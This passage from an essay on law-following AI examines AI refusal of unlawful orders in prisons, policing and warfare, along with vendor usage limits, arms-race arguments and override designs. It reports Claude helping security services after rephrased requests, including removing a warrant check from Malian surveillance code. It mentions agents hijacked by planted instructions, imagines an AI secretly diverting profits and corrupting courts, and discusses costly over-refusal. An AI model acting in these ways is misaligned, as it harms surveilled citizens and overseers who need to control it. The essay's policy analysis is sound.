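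Selective enforcement is harder still, and it may be impossible to prove afterwards. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan worry that AI agents at the US tax agency could pick political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision to do so.

### The prison warden

The fullest example of this kind in *Law-Following AI* concerns a state prisoner who must take medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison physician telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner tries to reach his lawyer to get an emergency court order, but the lawyer cannot call back until the next day, and by then the damage is permanent.

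O'Keefe and colleagues compare a human prison warden with an AI agent that runs the prison by sending orders to staff, and assume that the state has strong immunity from lawsuits. A warden who is deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs clearly breaks the law, because the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids this. But whether the prisoner receives any money depends on whether the warden is human.

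| Possible source of compensation | Human warden | AI warden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The warden | The prisoner can sue under Section 1983 | No claim, because the AI is not a "person" under the statute |
| The state, on the warden's behalf | It will probably pay the damages | The warden owes no damages for it to pay |
| The state directly | Immune | Immune |
| The medical staff | The forged note deceived them | The forged note deceived them |

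The prisoner has nobody to sue over the AI warden's decision, but only under these assumptions. If a human official had ordered the AI to stop the medicine, the prisoner could try to sue that official. A prisoner in a county jail might be able to sue the county, because US courts allow Section 1983 suits against local governments whose policies cause a violation. Legislators could also make the state liable for what its AI agents do.

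But compensation would not restore the man's sight, whereas a law-following warden would have refused to forge the note. A refusal further down the chain would be less dependable. If a separate AI system ran the pharmacy, it would receive what appeared to be a doctor's order to stop a medicine. Doctors stop medicines for good reasons, such as an allergic reaction, and a pharmacy system that refused all these orders would injure other prisoners.

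The courts' availability in policing mainly helps the officer, who can usually wait for a warrant. The prisoner in this example had a lawyer and a good claim but still ran out of time within a day. An AI system's failure to refuse when it should may therefore be as irreversible in a prison as in war.

A government could avoid the problem by not using AI agents to run prisons. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on banning such uses but give several reasons to doubt that bans are wise, including that AI could improve public services and that foreign competitors might adopt it anyway. The argument about competitors is much weaker for prisons than for armies, because foreign powers gain no advantage when people run American prisons.

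### Vendors' limits on police use

The best-documented American dispute over police use of AI concerned a company's rules. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies, who wanted an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's policy also limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use Claude. The account comes from two unnamed senior officials, and Anthropic declined to comment.

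The officials suspected that the company was enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons. One said it amounted to a moral judgement about how law-enforcement agencies do their jobs. They also complained that the terms were vague, and the policy did not in fact define "domestic surveillance" for police work. For some top-secret work, contractors had no other leading model to switch to.

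This was a vendor restriction. People at Anthropic turned the contractors down, and nothing in the account suggests that Claude itself refused an order or that anybody thought the tasks were illegal. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that police with legal authority could monitor people. That wording is closer to a legal refusal standard, because a warrant would make the monitoring permissible.

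Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), since replaced, placed unusually broad limits on law enforcement. It allowed official use only for back-office work, such as summarising documents, and for analysing data to find missing people. It separately banned predictive policing and the use of Claude to decide on parole or sentences. The company could agree different terms with particular government customers.

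| Police task | Lawful in the United States? | Under the 2024 policy | What a refusal would be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise a suspect's messages to a child | Yes | Probably allowed | Wrongful, most likely from a safety filter |
| Search data for a missing child | Usually | Allowed | Wrongful, unless the search itself broke the law |
| Track a suspect's phone with a valid warrant | Yes | Prohibited | Vendor restriction |
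| Track the phone without a required warrant | No | Prohibited | Legal refusal, though the policy forbids it too |
| Falsify an arrest report | No | Prohibited | Legal refusal, though the policy forbids it too |

The third task is where the officials' complaint is strongest. A judge has approved the tracking, and a company forbids it anyway.

Anthropic has revised the wording twice since. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) conceded that the various exceptions had made it hard to tell what was permitted, and said that the new text left the limits unchanged. The *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". This differs greatly from the blanket ban of 2024, at least in tone, but it may change little for an agency such as ICE, because the policy still governs how customers use the model. The *2026 Usage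 Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, some of them prompted by cases of surveillance.

Such limits can also affect police forces that never deal with the developer. Thomson Reuters sells legal and investigative databases, and the third-party terms it has published for its products include an older version of Anthropic's policy, with the ban on law-enforcement applications. A detective using those products might not know which company set the limit.

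President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI covers national-security agencies, so it has little effect on ordinary police forces. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that it replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework had banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. EPIC, a privacy group, also objects that the new text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the country. If a developer copied that phrase into a model's legal standard, the model would overlook violations against most of the people whom immigration officers investigate.

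### Police and security services abroad

Anthropic's misuse report has more direct evidence of what a model does when security services ask for help. The company banned accounts in China that it linked to city police and state security bodies. Claude refused one user's request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. In another of these cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

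Similarly, Claude refused openly worded requests from Iranian security units for profiling and propaganda, but it often helped them write surveillance software. One unit used Claude to build a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. Harm can be harder to recognize in a request for code than in a request to profile a dissident.

These breached Anthropic's policy, but it is less clear how many were refused on legal grounds or should have been. A model that followed Chinese law might have had little legal basis for refusing to help with a police report on petitioners. A vendor restriction may protect people better than legal refusal where local law permits repression, though it is harder to justify in a democracy with independent courts.

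Mali is a better test of legal refusal. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. This looks like a missed refusal, since a law-following model that knew the rule should have refused. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the system, which already ran on local servers with other models.

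The report describes notable cases that Anthropic says are not typical, so it cannot show how often Claude refuses police requests. Attempts that failed at the first refusal may never have become cases, and Anthropic cannot count attempts it did not detect.

### Criminals with unconstrained tools

If criminals use AI that never refuses, police with cautious AI may fall behind. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, that some of the people in the company's report had moved to open-source models when safeguards caused too much friction. He was speaking of state surveillance, but criminals can download the same models.

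Many criminals also manage with a constrained model. Anthropic found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, using Claude to break into companies, so refusals had evidently not stopped them. One collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. For about three weeks, another intruder used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others.

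The objection is strong for cybercrime investigations. A detective who has to work out what a piece of malware does while thieves are still copying files needs a model that will analyze it. The objection is also fairly strong for fraud and for undercover work online, where officers may lawfully pretend to be someone else. In all these tasks, the refusals that hold police back are wrongful, and better training can reduce them.

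Legal limits sometimes put police at a disadvantage. A criminal can hack into a server at any time, while an officer may need a warrant to access the same server, which may be empty by the time the warrant is issued. Police had this disadvantage long before AI. If the delay is too long, legislators can speed up warrants or widen the emergency exceptions, and a law-following system would apply the new rules.

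The objection that criminals use unrestricted models does not apply when an AI refuses to help withhold a prisoner's medicine or falsify an arrest report. Blinding an inmate by withholding medicine does not help a prison against criminals, and a gang's use of an unrestricted model gives an officer no reason to lie about an arrest.

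## Whether refusal is a weakness against rivals or a stabilizing norm

A police force can usually afford to obey the law when criminals don't, because it is much stronger than they are. An army may face an opponent as strong as itself. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of imperfect alignment, and planners can make a similar case against legal refusal:

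1. Rivals will field AI systems that never refuse.
2. A force whose systems never refuse has a military advantage over one whose systems sometimes do.
3. The advantage is large enough to affect who wins.
4. Nobody can make refusal cheap enough to remove most of the advantage.

A rival whose systems obey every order could gain an advantage in two ways. Its systems would lose no time to wrongful refusals, and they would carry out unlawful orders, some of which may help to win a war. Developers of systems that refuse unlawful orders can reduce the lost time by making wrongful refusals rarer, but they can't allow useful unlawful acts without abandoning legal refusal.

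### What rivals require of their AI

There is little public evidence on what the Chinese and Russian armed forces require of their AI. Chinese officials talk mostly about human control. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a national safety framework from 2024 calls for preventing autonomous behaviour that could rival human control, and Xi Jinping has stressed the same point. At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats have urged caution on military AI to prevent miscalculation and arms races. The government is also writing rules to keep decisions with the users of AI agents.

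None of this amounts to legal refusal, because a system that always defers to its user will carry out that user's unlawful orders. But the Chinese Communist Party has reason to avoid weapons that obey everybody, because the army answers to the party, and a drone fleet that obeyed any general with the right password would be as useful to a mutineer as to the leadership. Chinese systems will therefore probably refuse some orders, especially from people the party has not authorised. The first premise is too strong, but planners need only a weaker version, in which a rival's systems reject disloyal orders but carry out any crime the leadership wants.

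Chinese models currently refuse some requests. DeepSeek R1 refused about a quarter of the veterans' questions in the EdgeRunner study. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers used the answers of leading American models to train smaller models that run locally. This technique, called distillation, can pass on a model's refusals along with its skills, but researchers choose which answers to train on and could leave the refusals out.

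Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argued that existing law is enough, a position that is compatible with any kind of software. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. A planner would be rash to assume that those commanders will buy systems that refuse such strikes.

### The time that wrongful refusals cost

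Suppose a headquarters' planning system processes 1,000 proposed targets a day, roughly the pace of the first day of the war on Iran. If the system wrongly refuses 1% of them and a lawyer needs fifteen minutes to clear each one, refusal delays ten strikes and takes two and a half hours of a lawyer's time. An enemy whose systems never refuse would gain almost nothing from that. If the system wrongly refused 30%, the lawyers would need 75 hours and the enemy would have a real advantage.

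These averages treat all targets alike, so they understate how much refusal can weaken a force. A missile launcher may park beside an apartment block for ten minutes, fire and drive away. The civilians nearby make a refusal more likely, and the launcher will be gone before the lawyer has finished the review. If wrongful refusals fall mostly on targets like this, a rate of 1% could reduce a force's effectiveness by far more than 1%.

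Whether the loss matters also depends on how close the rivals are in AI capability. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a low rate of wrongful refusals would hardly erase the American lead. Between forces with equally good AI, a few lost launchers could matter more.

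The speed argument is therefore good against a model that refuses a third of sensitive requests, but weak against one whose mistaken refusals are rare and involve targets that stay put. No public test has measured refusals on fleeting targets specifically, so it is unclear how much rare mistakes would matter there.

### Whether unlawful acts pay

Some war crimes have a military purpose. The German submarine commander who sank the *Peleus* said he had fired on the wreckage to hide the sinking from Allied patrols. Allied aircraft still found his submarine within two months.

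The best data on whether harming civilians helps the side that does it come from insurgencies. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, studied Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They counted the civilians killed by Coalition forces and by insurgents, then compared those counts with the number of insurgent attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces the following week. They reasoned that luck largely decides whether a stray bullet hits somebody, so once they had controlled for the recent trend in local violence, any change in attacks after a civilian death was probably caused by that death.

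They then compared weeks in which districts had similar recent histories of violence. Each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the next week. The median fatal incident killed two civilians and the average district had about 277,000 people, so one such incident led to roughly 0.9 extra attacks. The increase lasted between two and five weeks. Killing civilians seemed to hurt the insurgents as well, because their attacks fell afterward, although this result was weaker.

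Condra and Shapiro's explanation for the pattern is that civilians who are angry with one side stop telling it where its enemies are. Shaver and Shapiro (2021) later found direct support for this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, which used declassified records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did so.

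The direction of the effect in Iraq is more certain than its size. Condra and Shapiro's simpler regression implies an effect about sixty times smaller than the matched comparison. The effect was also concentrated in urban districts. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper that both men co-wrote, found that civilian casualties increased later violence in Afghanistan but found no similar reaction in Iraq.

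Shapiro told an audience in Washington that avoiding ten average incidents of civilian casualties in Helmand Province, Afghanistan, meant six fewer attacks on US personnel and one fewer American casualty, RFE/RL reported.

Condra and Shapiro cite contrary evidence from Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, where insurgent activity fell in villages that Russian forces had shelled at random. Terror may work when people are too frightened to help anybody, or when a government does not need their cooperation.

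These findings apply only partly to AI. Most of the Iraqi civilians in the data died by accident, and many of the attacks that killed them were probably lawful, so a law-following system would have prevented only some of the deaths. The findings also depend on civilians who can inform on fighters living among them, and a warship crew in the Taiwan Strait would not rely on such tips. It looks doubtful that unlawful violence brings an advantage in an occupation or a counterinsurgency, but there is hardly any evidence from the past few decades about wars between great powers.

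Even when a crime would bring an advantage, an AI that refuses illegal orders gives up only what the law already requires human troops to give up. A state that wants obedient AI to gain that advantage wants to be free to break the law. American officials have not asked for that freedom, and they say that the Pentagon gives only lawful orders. Their argument that refusal weakens the country against its rivals therefore has to rest on cases where AI refuses lawful orders and on cases where lawyers disagree about what is lawful.

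### How an enemy could exploit a refusal rule

An enemy that knows what a system will refuse to attack can use those refusals to protect its forces. It first has to learn the rule, perhaps by buying the same commercial model, recovering a crashed munition, or sending out decoys and noting which ones the system doesn't attack. It can then park rocket launchers in school playgrounds, paint red crosses on ammunition stores, or move troops by ambulance.

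A rival may be able to trigger a refusal with false information, without moving anything. *Treaty-Following AI*, which extends the idea of law-following agents to treaties, warns that attackers can hijack AI agents by feeding them false inputs or planting hidden instructions in material the agents read. Faking a report that a bunker shelters refugees is easier than finding refugees to put there.

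Armed groups already shelter behind civilians because they expect human commanders to hold fire. Software that refuses such strikes makes this tactic more reliable. If 40% of pilots would hold fire near a school, a launcher crew parked there still runs a serious risk, but it would be safe from drones that all follow the same rule and hold fire every time.

The law of war limits how much an enemy can gain by hiding behind protected people and sites. A hospital that fighters use for attacks can lose its protection, normally after they ignore a warning. Painting a red cross on an ammunition store does not protect it. Civilians used as shields still count in the proportionality assessment, but an important enough target can outweigh the expected harm to them. A system that applied these rules would attack some staged sites, whereas one that broke off whenever its camera detected a person would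 spare them all. Much of the danger therefore comes from using crude rules in place of the law. A system that applied the law would still need to detect that fighters were using a hospital as a firing position, and the enemy would try to conceal this.

Armed forces could also keep the exact rule secret and change it often. Secrecy would protect civilians as well as soldiers, since an enemy who is unsure whether a school will stop a strike has less reason to put a launcher there. But secrecy would also make it harder to show other countries that the systems refuse unlawful orders.

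Obedience is also a weakness, because an intruder who steals a commander's login could order an obedient system to bomb a refugee camp and leave the commander's country to take the blame. A system that refused manifestly unlawful orders would reject that order whoever sent it.

### Buyers who prefer the model that refuses least

Competition between companies may weaken refusal sooner than competition between states, because buyers notice refusals much more easily than failures to refuse. An officer whose lawful request is refused will complain the same day, but one whose unlawful request is granted has no reason to report it.

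Suppose an agency tries two models on the same 10,000 instructions, of which 10 are unlawful.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlawful instructions refused | 9 | 0 |
| Lawful instructions wrongly refused | 100 | 50 |
| Total refusals | 109 | 50 |

An agency that compares only the totals will buy Model B, which carries out every unlawful instruction. Model A's developer could win the next contract by carefully cutting its wrongful refusals from 100 to 40, but it would be quicker to train the model never to refuse. If one developer does that and gains customers, the others will face pressure to do the same, even if none of them wanted to sell a model that helps with crimes.

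Military buyers have punished Anthropic for its limits on use, most visibly when the Pentagon replaced Claude, and the pressure spread to companies that used Anthropic's products. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove those products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). A contractor that sells to both civilian and military customers might find it simplest to drop such a vendor everywhere.

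Within a month the Air Force told the contractors that they could disregard the instruction for now. The National Security Agency meanwhile kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its senior officials argued that losing Mythos would make it much harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. A company can evidently keep some customers who dislike its terms if its model is exceptionally good, but it has less bargaining power if its model is average.

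These episodes concerned vendor restrictions, and there is no well-known case of a military buyer dropping a model because it refused an unlawful order. Lawfulness can even help sales. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that Scale AI advertised its military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the norms of humanitarian law.

A legal requirement that applied to every vendor would remove much of the incentive to compete by refusing less. Car makers do not gain customers by leaving out seat belts, because the law requires all of them to fit them. Without legislation, an agency could still score both kinds of error in its purchasing tests, so that Model B would fail on the ten unlawful instructions. Neither measure would bind foreign suppliers or an American company's foreign customers, so solving the commercial problem eventually depends on what states will agree to.

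### Promises made by states with obedient agents

The opposing view is that refusal could make a state's promises more believable. In an early essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe begins by observing that states and companies can act only through their agents. If one party cannot show that its agents will keep an agreement, the other has little reason to sign.

In his example, two companies, X and Y, are racing to build very advanced AI. They consider slowing down to meet common safety standards and splitting the profits. X worries that Y will tell its AI to maximise the value of Y's shares. The AI could then create a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y's accounts, so X could not easily claim its half even if it found out. Y's AI might also corrupt the courts. Expecting this, X refuses the deal, and both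 companies keep racing.

O'Keefe proposes that the companies promise that all their advanced agents will follow the law. A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, would examine the agents and how the companies built them. The companies would instruct the agents to treat the agreement as binding, and would settle any ambiguity by choosing the more restrictive reading. Neither company could use AI to its advantage in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it. O'Keefe thinks such an agreement would probably not be foolproof, but would give each company much more assurance than it would have without one.

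The rule about ambiguity has an operational drawback that the essay does not discuss. An agent that reads every doubtful clause as a prohibition will refuse more often, including when the parties never meant to forbid anything. Two companies dividing profits can tolerate the extra refusals more easily than two armies can.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the argument to states, proposing agents that obey their instructions except where these would breach a particular treaty. If two nuclear powers promised not to interfere with each other's early-warning satellites, an obedient but lawless agent might still disable one on its own initiative, having judged that this would help its government. The other country could not tell whether anybody had ordered the attack and would probably assume that somebody had. A government that meant to keep its promise would therefore have trouble proving it.

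The article predicts that such agents would violate treaties more often than people would, partly because they don't need to fear punishment and are less likely to leak to journalists. It also cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. These experiments tested everyday dishonesty, so they are stronger evidence for the general point than for any forecast about nuclear powers.

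A treaty-following agent has a narrower task than a law-following one, which could be an advantage. Its designers would work from one text, which the parties could draft with software in mind, instead of the whole of humanitarian law. But a state can usually withdraw from a treaty, and once it had lawfully done so, its agents would have no reason to refuse.

### Allies and escalation

Refusal might also reassure allies. A country that supplies intelligence for another's strikes can share the blame if the strikes are unlawful. Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in 2025 because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes on them. An ally might share more if it knew that the system receiving its intelligence would refuse to target survivors in the water. But it might still hold back if it thought the whole campaign was unlawful.

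Allies also need to know that help will come. Refusal in targeting software should reassure most of them, but a government whose cities depend on American air defences would be alarmed to hear that those defences might wrongly refuse to fire.

The claim that refusal slows escalation has less support. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares military AI to the trading programs behind the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes. Selling as prices fell was sensible for each program, but together the programs drove prices down further. Two armies' AI systems might react to each other in the same way before anybody could stop them. The essay proposes a battlefield version of the stock market's circuit breaker, which suspends trading when prices move too fast. Treaties would define a measure of escalation,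 based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts, and AI systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks when it rose too quickly. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

That is quite different from legal refusal. A law-following system stops at unlawful acts, but much of what escalates a war is lawful. Once a war has begun, a law-following system would destroy a radar or sink a frigate as quickly as an obedient one, because neither act breaks the law. A stock exchange can also halt everyone's trading at once, whereas one army's refusals do nothing to slow its enemy. The essay concedes that a pause could favour an aggressor who stays just below the threshold that triggers it, and could lead to some early defeats for the defenders.

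Refusal would slow escalation mainly where the next step is a crime, such as bombing a city in revenge. That could still matter a great deal, because attacks on civilians make it harder for either government to stop escalating.

### What states have promised so far

The closest thing to an existing norm is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration commits endorsing states to using military AI only in ways that comply with humanitarian law, according to a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote in the workshop report.

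The declaration is not legally binding, and it leaves the duty with the state. A government could comply with that passage using perfectly obedient software, as long as its commanders never gave an unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that humanitarian law mostly regulates how forces use weapons, and only occasionally how manufacturers design them. However, states must review new weapons for legality before fielding them, and that review would be a natural place to test whether a system refuses unlawful orders.

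China and the United States have begun to make promises to each other about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview, quoted by AsiaOne, he described the agreement as covering "major military actions", which is much narrower. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

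Keeping a human involved would not ensure that an unlawful order is refused, since that human may be the one giving it. But the agreement weakens the claim that neither power will accept any limit on military AI while the two are competing.

### Why enemies sometimes keep the laws of war

States have sometimes obeyed the laws of war even when fighting enemies they hated. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) explains this mainly by reciprocity, meaning that each side holds back because it expects the other to return its restraint and retaliate for violations. He finds that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. He also finds that democracies are more likely to comply if they have ratified, but that ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave.

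About 4% of the Western soldiers whom Germany captured in the Second World War died in its camps, compared with 57% of the Soviet soldiers, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial ideology surely explains much of the difference too, which weakens the comparison as evidence for reciprocity.

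Chilton doubts that Morrow's findings will apply as well to future wars. The data cover wars between states from 1899 to 1991, whereas most recent conflicts have been within states. Almost every country has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer shows which states intend to comply. Chilton suggests that, if Morrow is right, negotiating new treaties could show this again, but only if nobody pressures reluctant states into signing. Rivals would learn little about China's intentions from a treaty on refusal that it signed to end a trade dispute.

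Reciprocity also breaks down by accident. Morrow (2014) argues that violations by individual soldiers create "noise", which the other side may answer in kind even if no government wanted the violation. Morrow (2007) found the lowest compliance on issues where individuals have the most scope to break the rules. Reliable legal refusal could help by preventing soldiers from using AI weapons to shoot prisoners. A fault shared by every copy of a model would have the opposite effect. If hundreds of drones mistook ambulances for troop carriers on the same morning, the enemy would probably not believe it was a mistake.

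### What a norm of refusal would need

A norm of this kind would need to be visible, verifiable and reciprocal, and software makes all three difficult.

#### Visible

States can see whether a rival is holding prisoners or using gas, but when a strike does not happen, they cannot tell whether the software refused it or a commander never ordered it. A government could publish its legal standard and some of its test results, but publishing the exact conditions for a refusal would help an enemy stage them. The most promising rules to publish are those that an enemy gains little by knowing. If Russia learns that American drones will not fire on shipwrecked sailors, its ships can do little with the information. A published rule about how many civilians near a launcher will stop a strike would be far more useful to it.

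#### Verifiable

Legal refusal is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which satellites can count and which take months to build. A technician can replace a drone's model in minutes without changing the drone's exterior. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that a machine runs the version they tested, but only on the machines they get to see, and the state could keep an obedient version for wartime on a server elsewhere. Close inspection of a model might also expose its weaknesses or let the inspectors copy it. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a "security-transparency tradeoff" and says it has undermined earlier arms control agreements. The paper suggests that treaty-following agents might need fewer intrusive inspections because they would enforce the treaty themselves, but someone would still have to check that the agents in the field are the treaty-following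 ones.

A simple condition shows why this matters. Let *G* be what a state gains by secretly removing its systems' refusals, *L* what it loses if others find out and abandon the norm, and *d* the chance that they find out. Cheating pays when:

*G* > *d* × *L*

If inspectors are almost certain to detect cheating, the state is deterred whenever the loss from being caught is greater than the gain from cheating. If they have a 5% chance of detecting it, the loss has to be more than twenty times the gain. States could try to raise the chance of detection, *d*, through inspections and protection for whistleblowers, but the gain, *G*, matters as much. If unlawful violence brings no military benefit, as seems fairly likely in many military occupations, a state has little reason to remove refusals of unlawful orders, and the norm could hold there even with weak inspections. The norm would be hardest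 to sustain in a war for national survival, where both sides might believe that a few crimes could save them.

#### Reciprocal

The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners, even by a country whose enemy murders the prisoners it takes, and a law-following system would refuse to help carry them out. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that restraint in war depends on reciprocity in practice, even where the legal texts deny it. If that is right, a force whose systems cannot retaliate in kind needs other ways to punish violations, such as sanctions, prosecutions or lawful attacks it had been holding back.

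The rules are looser for promises that go beyond protecting people. Suppose two nuclear powers had promised to leave each other's early-warning satellites alone, and one broke that promise. Treaty law would generally allow the other to suspend its own promise, and its treaty-following agents would then stop refusing to attack the satellites. Such an agreement has a threat of retaliation built into it. It could also collapse quickly, because a government can change the instructions of all its agents in an afternoon, perhaps after mistaking a satellite's breakdown for an attack.

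## Warnings, referral and override instead of outright refusal

Most objections to legal refusal concern its costs to the force that uses it. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), Arthur Holland Michel raises a different objection, which would apply even to a machine that never misread the law. He argues that if a machine stops someone from breaking the law, that person has not chosen to obey it. The laws of war assume that people can break them and choose not to. When a weapon declines an officer's order to attack a crowd, the officer has neither complied nor violated, and Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing". He thinks the problem grows as designers tie refusals more explicitly to legal rules, so it should be worst for legal refusal.

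If a system refuses an officer's unlawful order to attack a crowd, the people in the crowd survive, just as they would if the officer had chosen to follow the law. Holland Michel concedes that the consequences might be indistinguishable. Refusal does take a choice away from the officer, but a speed limiter also takes a choice away from a lorry driver, and few people think it makes the road worse. Refusal also doesn't erase the officer's decision, because the order stays in the log and many legal systems treat an attempted crime as a crime.

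The objection is more persuasive as a point about habits, because an officer who has relied on software for years to catch unlawful targets may be bad at spotting one when the software lacks the facts. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) describes a German case that illustrates the independent judgment an army could lose. A major refused to work on a NATO software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq, which he believed was illegal. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him and held that soldiers owe a "thinking" obedience. An army that wants this kind of obedience has to keep letting its soldiers make decisions that require judgment.

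### Silence read as clearance

Users may also treat the absence of a warning as legal approval. Grimal and Pollard come close to making this a rule. In one of their scenarios, a submarine commander receives an order to launch nuclear missiles and then loses contact with headquarters. If the AI that checks the order finds nothing wrong, they write, "the order must be followed". Taken literally, this would remove the commander's duty to disobey unlawful orders, which every combatant has today.

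The absence of a warning is some evidence that an instruction is lawful. In the earlier example, where 10 of 10,000 instructions are unlawful and the system catches nine of them, an instruction it accepts has about a one in 9,900 chance of being unlawful, compared with one in 1,000 before the check. But the absence of a warning offers no assurance when a strike's target record is wrong, because the system and the user are relying on the same mistake.

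A narrow system can leave a force worse off. Suppose human reviewers working alone catch five of ten unlawful orders. The force then adds software that refuses only the three that are manifestly unlawful. If the reviewers stay careful and catch half of the other seven, an average of 3.5 get through. If they relax and catch only a fifth, an average of 5.6 get through, compared with five before the force added the software. These numbers are invented, but the real danger could be greater, since careful reviewers would probably have caught the manifestly unlawful orders anyway.

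Weapons that choose their own targets pose a further risk. The law permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but rarely obliges them to, so a soldier can spare one out of mercy or because the war is nearly over. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI warns that designers might program a law-abiding weapon to attack every lawful target it finds, which would turn the permission into an order. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review essay, argues that such weapons could comply strictly with humanitarian law and still conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind it.

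Designers could easily reduce the first of these risks by never displaying the word "cleared". The screen could instead show that the software found no objection, along with the records it checked and their dates.

### Four responses to a doubtful order

A system that flags an order as possibly unlawful can warn the user and log the warning, refer the order to a second officer or a lawyer, or hold it until a named person overrides the flag, instead of refusing outright. In the example of 10,000 instructions, the system flags 109, of which 100 are lawful. The times below are rough guesses.

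| Response | Staff time for 109 objections | What happens to the 100 lawful orders | What happens to the 9 unlawful orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn and log | 18 minutes, at 10 seconds each | They go ahead | They go ahead unless the user thinks again |
| Refer to a second officer or lawyer | 27 hours, at 15 minutes each | They go ahead late | They stop if the reviewer recognises the problem |
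| Require a named person to override | 9 hours, at 5 minutes each | They go ahead if somebody will sign | They go ahead if somebody will sign |
| Refuse with no override | None, though users must find another way to do the job | They stop | They stop |

Warnings are the least disruptive option and leave the choice to the user, which should satisfy Holland Michel. But they are easy to ignore, and when eleven in twelve are mistaken, users soon learn to dismiss them unread. Giving a specific reason helps, because an officer can check a claim that a building's record is ten years old but can do little with "this may be unlawful". *The Law-Following AI Framework* describes tests in which some models refused tersely and others cited the relevant rules of war. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained itself most often, about 80% of the time.

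Referral works when the person giving the order is unsure or has missed something. Under *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping military AI under state control, ambiguous or high-consequence cases would go automatically to higher levels of review. Authorised staff could reject or override a model's output, and that output could never trigger force directly. But referral is little use if the doubtful order came from the top, because the final reviewer is then the person who gave it.

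Lawyers can save time by doing some of the work before an operation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI system to an identified legal person and checking each of its acts against machine-readable legal terms as it happens. A military mission plan would be one such set of terms. Referral would then be needed only for cases the planners had not foreseen, though these are likely to be the hard ones.

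*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent proposal on who may override which refusals, for robots in general. It would let a user override a refusal based on illegality if the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it. One of its examples is a passenger who forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. It would not let a user override a refusal that protects other people nearby, because those people cannot consent to the risk.

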